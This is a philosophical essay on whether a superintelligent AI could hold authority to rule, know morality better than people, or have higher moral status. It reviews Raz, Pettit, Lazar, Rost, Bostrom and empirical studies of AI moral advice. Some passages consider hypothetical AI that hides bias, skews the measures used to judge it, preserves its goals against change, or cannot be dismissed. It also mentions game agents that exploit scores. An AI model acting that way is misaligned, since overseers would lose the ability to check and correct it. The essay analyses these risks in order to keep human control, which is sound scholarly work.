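The moral philosopher Stephen Darwall thinks that Raz's theory doesn't establish authority even where the better judge is plainly worth following. His example is a financial adviser whose client would do better following her instructions than investing on his own. The client has good reason to do what she says, but she has no standing to demand it, and he doesn't have to answer to her if he ignores her. Darwall holds that a duty to obey always comes with somebody's right to demand obedience, so he concludes that Raz has left out what makes someone an authority.

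Raz replied that someone can have a duty to follow directives without anyone having a matching right. On his view, a duty is a reason that applies to people whatever they want, and a duty to follow directives also replaces competing reasons. The normal justification thesis is supposed to explain only the duty, so its failure to explain the right is no objection to it.

A Razian can also say that the financial adviser is a bad example because nobody has to become richer. Her instructions amount to "if you want a larger pension, buy these bonds", and the client may prefer to spend the money. This reply doesn't cover the woman who manages the wood. She has a duty to keep walkers safe whether she wants to or not, and she will do it better by following her adviser.

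But her duty is to the walkers. If she ignores the adviser and a rotten branch breaks a walker's leg, the walker has a complaint against her, while the adviser can only say that he warned her. If a second adviser with an equally good record gave her the same recommendations, she could dismiss the first and follow the second without wronging anyone. So the first adviser's better judgement helps determine what she must do for other people, but it doesn't give him a claim to be obeyed.

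This matters because practical authority includes a right to direct people as well as their duty to comply. If Raz's reply works, superior judgement can produce the duty without the right. Raz accepted this, since he thought governments claim only the power to impose duties. But anyone who says a superintelligence would be entitled to rule also needs the right, which his theory doesn't establish. Star and Delmas, in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, suggest starting from a thinner notion of practical authority, as authority about action instead of belief. The tree adviser might have authority in this sense, but he would still have no standing to demand anything.

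Darwall also objects that Raz gives the wrong kind of reason. It may be useful to treat someone as an authority, just as it may be useful to believe something false, but the usefulness doesn't make that person an authority. The entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia argues that this objection isn't enough, because if having a duty just means having a reason of the kind Raz describes, the woman in the wood really has the duty.

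A harder case for Raz comes from the philosopher Thomas Christiano, who adapted an example by Bernard Williams. George hates the Nazis, and they ask him to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he would be worse at it than anyone else they could appoint. By doing as the Nazis direct, he slows their weapons production, which is what he has most reason to do. The normal justification thesis seems to imply that the Nazis have authority over him, which is hard to believe.

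One repair, proposed by Nathan Adams, is to require that an authority be trustworthy and recognise the responsibility that comes with changing what other people ought to do. Another is to require that the authority relationship be part of a reasonably just system. Either requirement would exclude the Nazis. Under both, a person does not gain authority merely because others do better by following that person's directives. Neither trustworthiness nor justice follows from being intelligent.

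### Deferring to an AI

People who follow an AI's advice are usually deferring to it, and can stop when they like. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks how far people should let an AI's judgement about what is true replace their own. He argues that some AI systems already qualify as epistemic authorities, because in a particular field they are much more reliable than the people who consult them.

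Lange first considers extending Raz's idea of pre-emption from action to belief. A doctor who consulted a more reliable diagnostic system would then set aside her own reasons and adopt its answer. The argument is the same as in the example of the wood: if the system has a better record than she does, mixing her opinion with its answer risks making her less accurate.

He rejects this view for three main reasons. First, even a very reliable system can miss something the doctor knows, and its good record may lead her to assume that the system has already taken it into account. Second, people who get most of their information through AI systems may find it hard to notice when those systems mislead them. Third, when a system gives an answer without reasons, a doctor who defers to it gives up her own reasons and gets none in return, so she depends on the system without understanding the case.

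Lange proposes instead that people add the system's answer to their own evidence, giving it a lot of weight. They should normally defer to it, but withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

- the question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated;
- there is evidence that it is biased or keeps making the same errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees with it;
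- the user has independent evidence that it probably did not consider.

In ordinary cases this leads to the same decisions as full replacement. Suppose that safe and dangerous trees are equally common in the wood, and that each person is equally good at recognising both sorts. When the woman and the adviser disagree, her opinion gives odds of 60 to 40 for her answer, and his gives odds of 90 to 10 for his. Combining them gives odds of six to one in his favour. She should still do what he recommends, though with slightly less confidence than if she had no opinion.

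Her own opinion matters more if other experts disagree. Suppose two more advisers, each right 75 times in 100 and independent of everyone else, both contradict the first. Their combined evidence, at three to one each, exactly balances his nine to one. Her weak opinion then decides the question, so discarding it would have been a mistake. Lange therefore seems right that a careful person should keep her own evidence. The case for fully replacing one's own opinion with the adviser's is strongest for people who overrate themselves. Someone who thinks she is right 95 times in 100 will overrule the adviser whenever they disagree, and so do no better than before.

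Lange concludes that few current systems will easily meet his conditions, because users would need ongoing checks on a system's reliability and ways to notice when it fails. He thinks some medical imaging systems come close, if they have passed clinical validation and doctors can question odd results.

His four grounds for doubt would be harder to apply to a superintelligence. No human expert would be as reliable, and people would seldom have evidence that it had overlooked. They might also miss a bias that it tried to hide. People could still stop deferring to it in principle, but they would rarely have a good reason to do so.

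### A kind master whom nobody can check

The political philosopher Philip Pettit would see something wrong with a ruler whose subjects could not control it, even if it had good aims and used its power only to help. He defines freedom as the absence of domination. People are dominated when they are subject to a power that could interfere with them at will and that they cannot check, even if it never interferes.

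The usual illustration is a slave with a kind master. The master never beats her, lets her choose her own work and gives her whatever she asks for. She may have more options than many free labourers. But all of this depends on his goodwill. Nobody would stop him if he decided to mistreat her, so she has reason to keep him happy. On Pettit's account, she is unfree even while he treats her well.

Other philosophers think that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If the master is certain never to interfere, they think the slave loses no freedom, though they can object to slavery on other grounds. This disagreement matters for a superintelligence because a well-designed one might be far more reliable than any slaveholder. But Pettit's account explains why a guarantee of the master's good character would not satisfy most opponents of slavery, who wanted the slave to have rights she could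 enforce against him.

Pettit thinks people can be subject to power without being dominated. A strong neighbour could injure a weaker one, but the police and the courts hold him accountable. A government can force people to pay taxes without dominating them if they share control over it on equal terms. So greater ability isn't itself the problem, and voters can be free under a brilliant prime minister whom they can remove.

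In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) applies similar concerns to AI. Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, uses the title phrase for automated systems that exercise power by shaping what people may know, what they may have and what options they get. He argues that power over others always needs justifying because it threatens their freedom, their equality and their ability to govern themselves together. A full justification has to show that the power serves good ends, that whoever holds it uses it through proper procedures, and that the right people hold it.

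Lazar's example is the smartphone software that warned people of contact with someone who had COVID-19. Google and Apple had to decide whether it should send data to a central database, which would have helped human contact tracers but reduced privacy. They chose a decentralised system. Lazar leaves open whether that was the right choice. He objects that two companies made the decision for everyone, which he thinks belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries.

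He draws the same conclusion about much more powerful systems. Even if researchers could make an AI's aims match human interests, they would have shown only that it served good ends. People would still need a way to understand and contest its decisions, and the system would need authority from the people it governed. He thinks it very unlikely that such a system could ever have proper authority, and compares giving it power to handing a country to a "benevolent but capricious human dictator". *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly argues that treating a well-aligned system as legitimate confuses performance with authorisation.

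The word "capricious" makes the comparison too easy, since the difficult case is a ruler that is both kind and dependable. Lazar relies partly on the fact that nobody can predict exactly what present systems will do, but later ones may be more predictable. His argument from equality is also less clear than it looks, because if everyone lived under the same machine, no human being would have to rank below another. They would all rank below the machine, but whether that is objectionable in the same way is part of the dispute.

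Lazar's argument about who should hold power is stronger, because it doesn't depend on the machine's faults. Even if Apple had chosen the best possible balance between privacy and public health, it would have had no right to make that choice for France. In *Lecture I* (2024), he raises the same question about AI companies, asking what democratic authorisation they think they have to pursue such a disruptive technology at all.

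### Six tests for a superintelligent authority

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) tries to identify exactly where government by a superintelligence would fail. The paper is a preprint, and Rost declares that he heads an organisation that studies how to govern AI systems much more capable than people. His argument is conceptual, so it depends on its reasoning.

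Rost makes the case as favourable to the machine as he reasonably can. The machine has authority only in a limited area, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions keep all other powers, can suspend or end its role, and must renew it periodically. He also assumes that the machine at least tries to do its job. He then applies six tests and treats each as necessary.

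| Test | What it requires | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons given for decisions | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | The authority explains itself and faces sanctions | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Failure that technical progress might fix, though this is disputed |
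| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its power | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government cannot cope | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | Government keeps working if it breaks down | Structural failure that better design might fix |

A failure is structural if it comes from the gap in ability or from having a single superior authority, rather than from the faults of a particular machine. Subsidiarity fails because the machine would do so well in its first area that people would want to give it more. Legislatures might vote it new powers, or it might exceed its mandate in a crisis and receive approval afterwards. The boundaries between areas are also vague. For example, a treaty on carbon emissions affects farming, transport and trade. Resilience fails because everyone would depend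 on one system. Rost thinks independent courts could help maintain the boundaries, and several machines checking each other could reduce the dependence.

He is less hopeful about legitimacy and non-domination. He separates reasoning that people can't inspect from reasoning that they couldn't follow even with full access to it. His example of the first is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether offenders would commit more crimes. Its developer kept its workings secret for commercial reasons. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing, but required warnings about its limitations. Better disclosure could solve the problem of secrecy, but it would not help citizens follow thoughts that no human can have.

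A large enough gap in intelligence would also make three of the tests fail together, because people could no longer assess what the machine does. They must understand the reasons for a decision to judge whether it is legitimate, evaluate the machine's performance to hold it accountable, and recognise abuses of power to contest them.

Suppose a court, an auditor and a parliamentary committee each overlook one abuse of power in ten. If they err independently, only one abuse in a thousand gets past all three, but one in ten does if they overlook the same abuses because none of them understands what the ruler is doing. Adding a fourth body that overlooks those abuses too wouldn't help. This is the most useful part of Rost's argument, because constitutions usually protect people by adding more checks.

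However, Rost infers too quickly that people couldn't assess a superior mind's reasons. He argues that a superintelligence limited to reasons humans can follow would lose its advantage. But finding a solution is often much harder than checking one. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone who knows the rules can check a finished grid in a few minutes. A superintelligence might likewise discover a vaccine and give people trial evidence they could assess. His argument works better for decisions that nobody can test this way, such as whether to threaten a neighbouring country.

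He also considers the objection that he has rigged the result by applying tests from democratic theory to a being he defines as beyond human understanding. He replies that the tests give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks, for example, largely pass the accountability test, while the European Commission leaves some domination in place despite several checks on it. This shows that it is possible to pass the tests, but not that a government should have to pass them if people would live much better under one that failed.

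### Good results without a right to obedience

Some philosophers, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia calls functionalists, argue that a state may rule without people's consent if its rule is necessary for urgent ends, such as peace or basic justice. They worry that if consent were required, a few people could block a just government out of spite or selfishness. A defender of rule by superintelligence could make the same argument. If such rule would prevent half of all child deaths, it seems perverse to refuse it because the superintelligence hadn't followed the right procedure. Lazar allows that a great enough good might override his objections, although it would not remove them.

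Rost calls this the strongest case for AI governance. He replies that people need independent standards to tell whether the results are good, and a superintelligence could influence both the results and the measurements. His objection holds for many goals, but people can count how many children die without understanding epidemiology. They would find it harder to tell how the superintelligence had achieved the result, or what it would do once it no longer needed their approval.

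The functionalist argument also justifies less than it may seem to. Suppose both pilots of an airliner collapse, and a passenger who can fly takes the controls. The others shouldn't interfere, and they should sit down if he asks them to, because their lives depend on it. His skill matters only because nobody else can land the plane. If the pilots recover, he has to give back the controls even if he flies better than they do. A superintelligence would likewise need to show that its rule was necessary, and it couldn't if people would achieve the same result by taking its advice.

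The argument is strongest where people would ignore good advice and others would die as a result. Even then, good results might justify the ruler's use of force without giving anyone a duty to obey. The political philosopher A. John Simmons thinks good results would not justify even the force. He imagines a state that seizes part of its neighbour's territory and governs the people there justly. Most readers feel that the state still has no right to rule them. Functionalists answer that readers are reacting to the violence and injustice that real annexations nearly always bring. They may be right, so the example doesn't settle the matter.

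Raz thought that political authorities get much of their legitimacy from coordinating people. Drivers have a reason to stop at a red light because other drivers are relying on them to stop. The light coordinates them without being intelligent, and a very intelligent person with a better plan for the traffic would cause accidents if only half the drivers followed it. People may therefore do better under a less intelligent authority if it is the one they already follow.

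Delegation is a more promising way to use a superior mind. Democracies let central banks set interest rates because elected politicians are tempted to boost the economy before elections and leave the inflation for later. Few voters could do the bankers' job or follow their models, but parliaments set the banks a goal, such as low inflation, and anyone can see whether prices are rising. Legislators can question the bankers, replace them or change the law. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, holds that delegation to independent agencies is legitimate only if they have clear, limited mandates and act openly.

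This arrangement shows that people can give binding powers to better judges without treating them as natural rulers. Parliament chose the bankers for their expertise, but their authority comes from the law that appointed them.

Something similar might work for a superintelligence in areas where people can measure the results themselves, and Rost suggests limiting its role to such areas. A more cautious course is to ask it only for advice. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, recommend this for AI tools that summarise what a population thinks. They want people to use the summaries as a guide and warn against letting them settle decisions. Advice leaves more room to correct mistakes than binding decisions do, though people who always followed it would gradually lose the ability to judge it.

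Both arrangements depend on people being able to take the power back. In Rost's account, Rome appointed Cincinnatus dictator in 458 BC to handle a military emergency. The term was limited to six months, and he resigned after sixteen days. Rost points out that Roman dictators lived among people who expected them to step down and could punish them if they refused. A parliament can likewise take back control of interest rates by passing a law, because the central bankers cannot stop it. A law dismissing a superintelligence would work only if the machine complied, or if people had kept both the power to switch it off and the skills to manage without it.

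## Whether a smarter mind knows better what is right

A ruler that nobody could dismiss would be less frightening if it were certain to do the right thing. Some philosophers have argued that a superintelligence would be certain to do right, because it would work out what is right just as it works out everything else. Plato's Socrates similarly claimed that nobody does wrong knowingly.

### From intelligence to goodness

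Each of the argument's four premises depends on a disputed view in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what morality is and how anyone could know about it.

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. This is moral realism.
2. People can discover moral truths by reasoning. Moral sceptics deny this.
3. A better reasoner discovers more of them. This requires moral knowledge to be enough like mathematics or physics for general ability to lead to it.
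4. Anyone who judges that she ought to do something is moved to do it. This is moral internalism. Externalists think a person can judge that she ought to give to charity and feel no inclination to give.

If all four are true, a superintelligence would be good as well as clever. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, attributes this kind of argument to the mathematician Olle Häggström. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real share is probably smaller.

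The premise that better reasoners discover more moral truths has some merit, because many moral mistakes come from mistakes of fact. Into the 1980s, surgeons operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they believed that babies hardly felt pain. A mind that understood nervous systems better would not have believed this. But the discovery that babies feel pain changed what surgeons did because they already thought pain mattered, and no further fact about nerves would have persuaded a surgeon who didn't care about it.

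Reasoning can also expose contradictions in what people believe. However, two people who start from different convictions may each reach a consistent view and still disagree.

Dung also reports a historical argument from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. This is weak evidence, since the regime drove out many scientists for being Jewish, and many educated people took part in its crimes.

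If moral realism is false, the argument fails as it stands. If no moral claim is true, there are no moral truths for a superintelligence to know better. If moral truths depend on the attitudes of a person or a society, a superintelligence might still tell people what their own values imply, as an accountant can tell a family that it can't afford both the holiday and the car. It would then be an expert on their values, though its own values might be quite different.

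Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant also argue that any agent with a consistent policy for acting must be ethical. Their argument need not assume that moral truths exist independently of reasoning. The philosopher Allan Gibbard objected that a perfectly consistent Caligula could want as much suffering as possible.

### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom denies that intelligence guarantees good goals. According to his orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. He pictures intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles (hence "orthogonal"), along which minds can vary independently. He imagines a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips.

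The thesis is about what is possible, so it could be true even if most clever minds were kind. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett accept that more capable AI models now tend to agree more closely with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to developers deliberately training them to.

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) object that the orthogonality thesis holds only if intelligence means skill at reaching given goals. They argue that a mind that surpassed people in every way would also be better at reflecting on its goals. If a person brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as pointless, a superintelligence should be able to too. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the standard argument for the danger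 of AI survives this objection.

Dung accepts that a superintelligence might reason about morality better than anyone and be able to reconsider its goals. But he argues that it would usually have no motive to change them. Someone who wants her football team to win has a reason not to start wanting the other team to win, because she might then switch sides. Likewise, a paperclip maximiser would have a reason not to become kind, because it would foresee that the change would lead to fewer paperclips.

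People sometimes change their deepest goals, but Dung suggests that their truly final goals may be basic drives, such as the drive to eat, which they don't revise. This is doubtful, since people on hunger strike put a cause above eating. He also suggests, more plausibly, that AI systems may get their goals in a way that has little to do with their reasoning, even if people don't get theirs that way.

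Dung argues that this problem remains even if internalism is true and anyone who judges an act to be wrong has a motive to avoid it, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. A professor might write excellent papers on why lying is wrong and feel no reluctance to lie. Even strict internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but they say she does not sincerely judge that lying is wrong, because she does not fully mean the words. A machine could similarly announce that killing is wrong and then kill everyone to make paperclips. Internalists would say that it had made no genuine moral judgement, which Dung calls "not comforting".

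Given Dung's reply, a defender of the argument needs some further reason to think that greater intelligence would change what a mind wants. A mind could have all moral knowledge and still want only paperclips, unless having that knowledge includes being moved by it. In that case, a mind can gain it by reasoning only if the reasoning also changes what the mind cares about.

Dung also finds some support for the orthogonality thesis in reinforcement learning, a method in which an AI system learns to maximise a score its designers chose. Designers can train a system to pursue almost any score, including a worthless one. Some systems trained on video games have learned to collect points by moving endlessly in circles instead of playing as intended. Dung leaves open whether training on just any score could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence.

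### Parfit's man and Petersen's paperclips

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures like anyone else, except those that will come on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the agony as much as anyone would. He has no false beliefs, since he knows how much it will hurt and that it will hurt him. Parfit thought his preference was irrational.

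If Parfit is right, some final goals are irrational, and turning people into paperclips may be one of them, in which case a perfectly rational superintelligence would not do it. Bostrom replies that the man in Parfit's example, who doesn't care about pain he will suffer on any future Tuesday, could be extremely good at getting what he wants and still be insensitive to what is worth wanting. This seems right if intelligence need not include having good ends, since the man has made no factual mistake that a cleverer mind could correct.

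Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, thinks this reply separates means and ends too sharply. He uses the philosopher Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who shares the man's indifference. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified on the day and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen argues that she is bad at pursuing even her own goals. Bostrom himself thinks that intelligent agents will generally try to keep their goals stable, because a later self with different goals would not carry out their plans.

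This does make Hortense look unintelligent, but it doesn't count against the paperclip maximiser, which has the same goal every day and so never has to work against itself.

Petersen's further argument starts from how hard it is to specify a goal. Designers who wanted a machine to make paperclips would have to decide whether staples count, and whether clips too small to hold paper do. They could not settle every such question in advance, so a superintelligence would have to learn what its goal was. Petersen thinks it would do this by looking for the set of beliefs and goals that fit together best.

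Those goals would have to fit with the goals of the machine's future versions. For software that can copy itself, a later self is not sharply distinct from a descendant. Petersen argues that the machine would then see its designers in the same way, as predecessors that had given it their goals. It would conclude that they wanted useful paperclips, and paperclips are useful only if there are people and paper. The designers' goals are not sharply distinct from other people's either, so the machine would end up reconciling everyone's. Petersen thinks this is at least very close to ethical reasoning.

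It is hard to accept that a machine would adopt its designers' goals just because it understood them. A daughter can understand that her parents raised her to take over the farm and still become a dentist.

Petersen himself puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at only about 30%. He concedes that a machine with a simple goal that needed no learning could still be very dangerous, and that several plausible claims are much less plausible together. For example, if an argument had six independent steps that were each 82% likely, the chance that all six were true would be about 30%.

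### Whether ethics professors behave better

Ethics professors spend their careers reasoning about what is right, so they provide some evidence on whether moral reasoning improves conduct. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, compared 198 of them with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked about eight matters:

- belonging to an academic society
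- voting
- keeping in touch with one's mother
- eating meat
- donating organs and blood
- answering students' emails
- giving to charity
- answering surveys honestly

The professors reported both what they thought was right and what they did. The researchers could also check some of the answers against direct evidence of behaviour.

The ethicists expressed somewhat stricter moral standards than the other two groups but did not behave significantly better on any of the eight issues, according to *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel 2011). Of the three groups, the ethicists showed the strongest link between attitudes and conduct on voting but the weakest on giving to charity. Schwitzgebel and Rust conclude in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, a review of their research, that ethicists behave on average no differently from other professors. A later survey of 417 professors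 in German-speaking countries got much the same results, except that the ethicists there were more likely to be vegetarian.

These studies don't test intelligence directly, because an ethicist isn't necessarily more intelligent than a chemist. They also cover mostly everyday matters, and people who find it hard to be good may be more drawn to studying ethics. A realist could add that people are weak-willed and that a superintelligence might not be. Even so, the results are a problem for anyone who expects moral insight to produce good conduct. Either years of moral reasoning gave these professors little extra insight, or the insight made little difference to how they behaved.

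### Taking a moral view on trust

Suppose a superintelligence tells a man that it is wrong to eat octopus. He can't see why, but the machine has been right about everything he could check. People readily believe a geologist who says a rock is 300 million years old. But it sounds odder to say, "Eating octopus is wrong, though I have no idea why. A machine told me." Philosophers call this relying on moral testimony, and they disagree about whether it is a good way to form moral beliefs.

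This may seem odd because the man would gain a belief without understanding the reasons for it. He would not know whether eating squid was also wrong, or whether he could eat an octopus that had died of old age. That is a reason to want an explanation as well, but not to ignore the warning. If the machine is right, it is better for the octopuses that he stop eating them now than wait until he understands why.

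People should also sometimes trust another person's moral judgement over their own. A manager deciding whether to dismiss an employee she dislikes would be wise to ask a fair-minded colleague and give his opinion more weight than her own.

So it would be a mistake to reject all moral testimony, but knowing whom to trust is harder. The manager can choose her colleague well because she has seen him treat people fairly in cases where she had no grudge and could judge for herself. A superhuman moral judge would be most useful on questions that nearly everyone gets wrong, but people could not check its answers to those questions against their own judgement. The woman who managed the wood could cut down some trees and look inside, but there is no similar test for whether eating octopus is wrong.

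Suppose a machine agrees with a woman on 95 moral questions out of 100. She could conclude that it is reliable and she is probably wrong about the other five, or that its values differ from hers in five important ways. She could not learn which conclusion is right by finding more questions on which they agree, and the machine might have chosen its 95 answers to gain her trust.

She could ask professional ethicists, but they disagree with each other. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program for advising doctors. A medical ethicist trained it by judging possible responses to cases such as a patient refusing treatment. The program could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, so at best it approximated the opinions of one ethicist. *Limitations of Computational Morality* notes that proposals for artificial moral experts assume that moral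 expertise is possible.

People should not dismiss a more intelligent machine just because it disagrees with them. If such a machine had told a slaveholder in 1780 that slavery was wrong, he might well have decided that the machine was faulty. People today may be making equally bad mistakes. They could ask the machine for its reasons, and it might point out a fact they had missed or show that one of their beliefs conflicts with a firmer one. They could then judge for themselves instead of taking its word. But a very persuasive machine could also convince them of something false, so they should hear from its critics before they act.

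### How people rate a machine's moral advice

In two studies published in 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues tested what people think of moral advice from AI models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* described both studies from an earlier draft. In one, 501 American adults rated moral explanations written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and by other people. They rated the model's as slightly more correct, trustworthy and thoughtful.

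In the other study, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They found advice from a newer model, GPT-4o, more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. Their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. According to Scientific American, the researchers wrote that such models have in some respects "achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning".

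Part of the difference may come from wording, because GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah did. In an earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without telling them who had written each one. The participants preferred GPT-4's evaluations to those of university students. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes that preference to style.

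In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026), Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch tried to remove this difference by giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate. They used 20 dilemmas that appeared in the column after GPT-4's release. Their raters included members of the public, business students, and a panel of academics and clergy. The raters found the two sources about equally useful when they scored the advice separately, but preferred the model's advice 57% of the time when they had to choose. The academics and clergy chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so their preference could easily be due to chance.

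In the main experiment, with 642 people, 72.6% wanted a human adviser before they had seen any advice. Among those who read both pieces of advice, 53.2% preferred the human's when the authors were labelled, compared with 46.3% when they were not.

These studies show that people find the models' moral advice at least as good as a respected ethicist's. The researchers had no independent list of correct answers, so the studies don't show whether the advice was right. If 900 people share a mistaken belief about what adult children owe their parents, they will give high marks to an adviser who repeats it and might give low marks to one who correctly tells them they are wrong.

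*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* compares 1,000 answers from each of two OpenAI models to the trolley problem, in which someone can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Pulling the lever was the advice in 41.5% of answers from GPT-4o and 99.2% of those from o1-mini, a model designed for step-by-step reasoning. When the question was whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, none of GPT-4o's answers favored pushing him, but 40.1% of o1-mini's did. If o1-mini is the better reasoner, then better reasoning came with different moral answers. The figures can't show whether those answers were better, because that depends on whether it is right to push the man.

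People may follow moral advice that is inconsistent. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports that in December 2022 ChatGPT argued sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one person to save five. Its advice still influenced the people who read it.

People also tend to assume that a more intelligent machine is more moral. Myers and Everett ran nine studies with 3,895 participants. In one, British participants read about either a man called Tom or a machine called OmegaAI, with either very low or extremely high intelligence. They expected both the man and the machine to be more moral when highly intelligent. In later studies, the researchers told participants that intelligence meant only the ability to achieve whatever goal one has, but participants still expected more intelligence to bring a better understanding of morality and a stronger wish to act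 morally. However, in the study of Tom and OmegaAI, higher intelligence did not make the machine seem less dangerous.

### If the machine did know better

If a superintelligence knew better than people what was right, people could tell that it did, and it always acted on what it knew, then people would have excellent reason to believe its moral advice. Price and Vold, two philosophers at Cambridge, think that safety will require ethically superhuman machines and that people will have to give them "moral authority". But they ask whether people are ready for "ethical overlords" and a life in "a well-curated moral zoo".

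"Moral authority" could mean being worth believing about morality or having a right to direct people. Suppose a woman's neighbour is a much better moral judge than she is, and he tells her, correctly, that she ought to give a tenth of her income to famine relief. She had this duty before he spoke. He may criticise her if she ignores it, but he may not take the money from her bank account. A government may tax her to pay for famine relief even if its ministers are worse moral judges than her neighbour, so its right to tax her must come from something other than superior moral judgement.

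Who may rule is itself a moral question. If people have a right to govern themselves even when they would do it worse, a mind that knew every moral truth would know this too, and a mind that always did right would respect it. If they have no such right, defenders of the machine's rule would still have to say what principle entitles it to rule. The machine's own answer would not be enough, because a machine that merely wanted power would also claim to be entitled to it.

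## Whether a smarter being has higher moral status or deserves reverence

A superior mind might claim only that its life and interests count for more than ours, not that it knows or judges best. Most people already think that human lives and interests count for more than those of other animals, and believe that a driver who can't avoid both a child and a dog should hit the dog. If their reason is that humans are cleverer than dogs, they seem to owe any being much cleverer than humans the same priority over us.

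### A threshold or a scale

Philosophers who tie moral status to mental ability disagree about whether status keeps rising with ability. On a scalar view, it does. On a threshold view, everyone above a certain level of ability has the same status, just as everyone who passes a driving test gets the same licence.

The scalar view would favor a superintelligence. Most people would let a mouse die to save a person, and on this view they would also have to let a person die to save a mind as far above us as we are above mice. But the same reasoning ranks humans against each other. If a hospital had one dose of a drug and two dying patients, the doctors would have some reason to give it to the patient with the higher test score. Jefferson's remark about Newton rules this out, and few people today would disagree with him.

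Christiano (2014), in *Rationality, Equal Status and Egalitarianism*, sets out the difficulty as three claims that can't all be true:

- A person's status depends on how much she has of certain traits, such as rationality.
- Some people have more of these traits than others.
- All people have equal status.

Defenders of the threshold hold that once a person has enough of the trait, having more makes no difference to her moral status. Christiano likes this solution but thinks that philosophers such as John Rawls never justified it. A real threshold needs a large change at the line and almost no change beyond it. Christiano can explain the large change. People can ask whether what they want is worth wanting, and then revise their aims or even their society. As far as anyone can tell, no other animal does this.

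Christiano finds it harder to explain why further increases in rationality shouldn't matter. He imagines two people with the same education listening to a Beethoven quartet. Both enjoy it, but one understands it far more deeply because of her greater rational capacity. If a drug could give the other listener the same capacity, it might seem unfair to withhold it. This suggests to him that differences in reason among people are like differences in talent, which may give us a reason to help the person with less but don't make the other person count for more.

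Christiano leans towards the view that reason beyond the human level does not raise moral status, but he is not fully satisfied with it. He admits that people have traditionally placed God and the angels above humans because of their much greater reason, which is awkward for this view.

A threshold based on mental ability will also leave some humans below it, and may put some animals above it. McMahan (2008), in *Challenges to Human Equality*, points out that some people with severe cognitive disabilities have mental capacities no higher than those of certain animals. One reply is that every human being shares in a rational human nature, even someone who will never be able to reason. McMahan doesn't see how the nature of other members of a species could determine what we owe to an individual who lacks that nature.

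If all humans have equal moral status because of something other than mental ability, a superintelligence doesn't rank above them just because it has more mental ability. Anyone who argues that status does depend on mental ability has to accept that some disabled people count for less than other people. Many people would see that as a good reason to reject the view that status depends on mental ability.

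Utilitarians don't rank beings by moral status. They give equal weight to equal interests, and favour a person over a mouse only when the person has more to lose. On this view, a superintelligence would count for more than we do only if it could enjoy or suffer more, and a brilliant machine with no feelings wouldn't count at all. Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, adds that people don't normally give more moral weight to someone whose joys and sorrows are unusually strong than to someone with a calmer temperament.

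He also imagines an AI with moral status that could split into a hundred copies in the morning and merge again at night. If each person counts once, it isn't clear whether this AI should count as one person, a hundred or something in between. It might get more than a single human's share even if nobody thought any of its copies superior.

### The debate over post-persons

The most detailed debate about superior moral status began in discussions of the genetic enhancement of humans. Its participants call ordinary people "mere persons" and beings with higher moral status "post-persons". In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Allen Buchanan doubted that post-persons could exist.

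Buchanan thought that a person is someone who can act on reasons and answer to others for what she does. Once she can do this, it doesn't matter how well she does it. Genetic engineers could give her a perfect memory and much better judgement, but she would still be a person, though a more impressive one. Buchanan also thought that nobody had explained what a threshold above personhood would be like.

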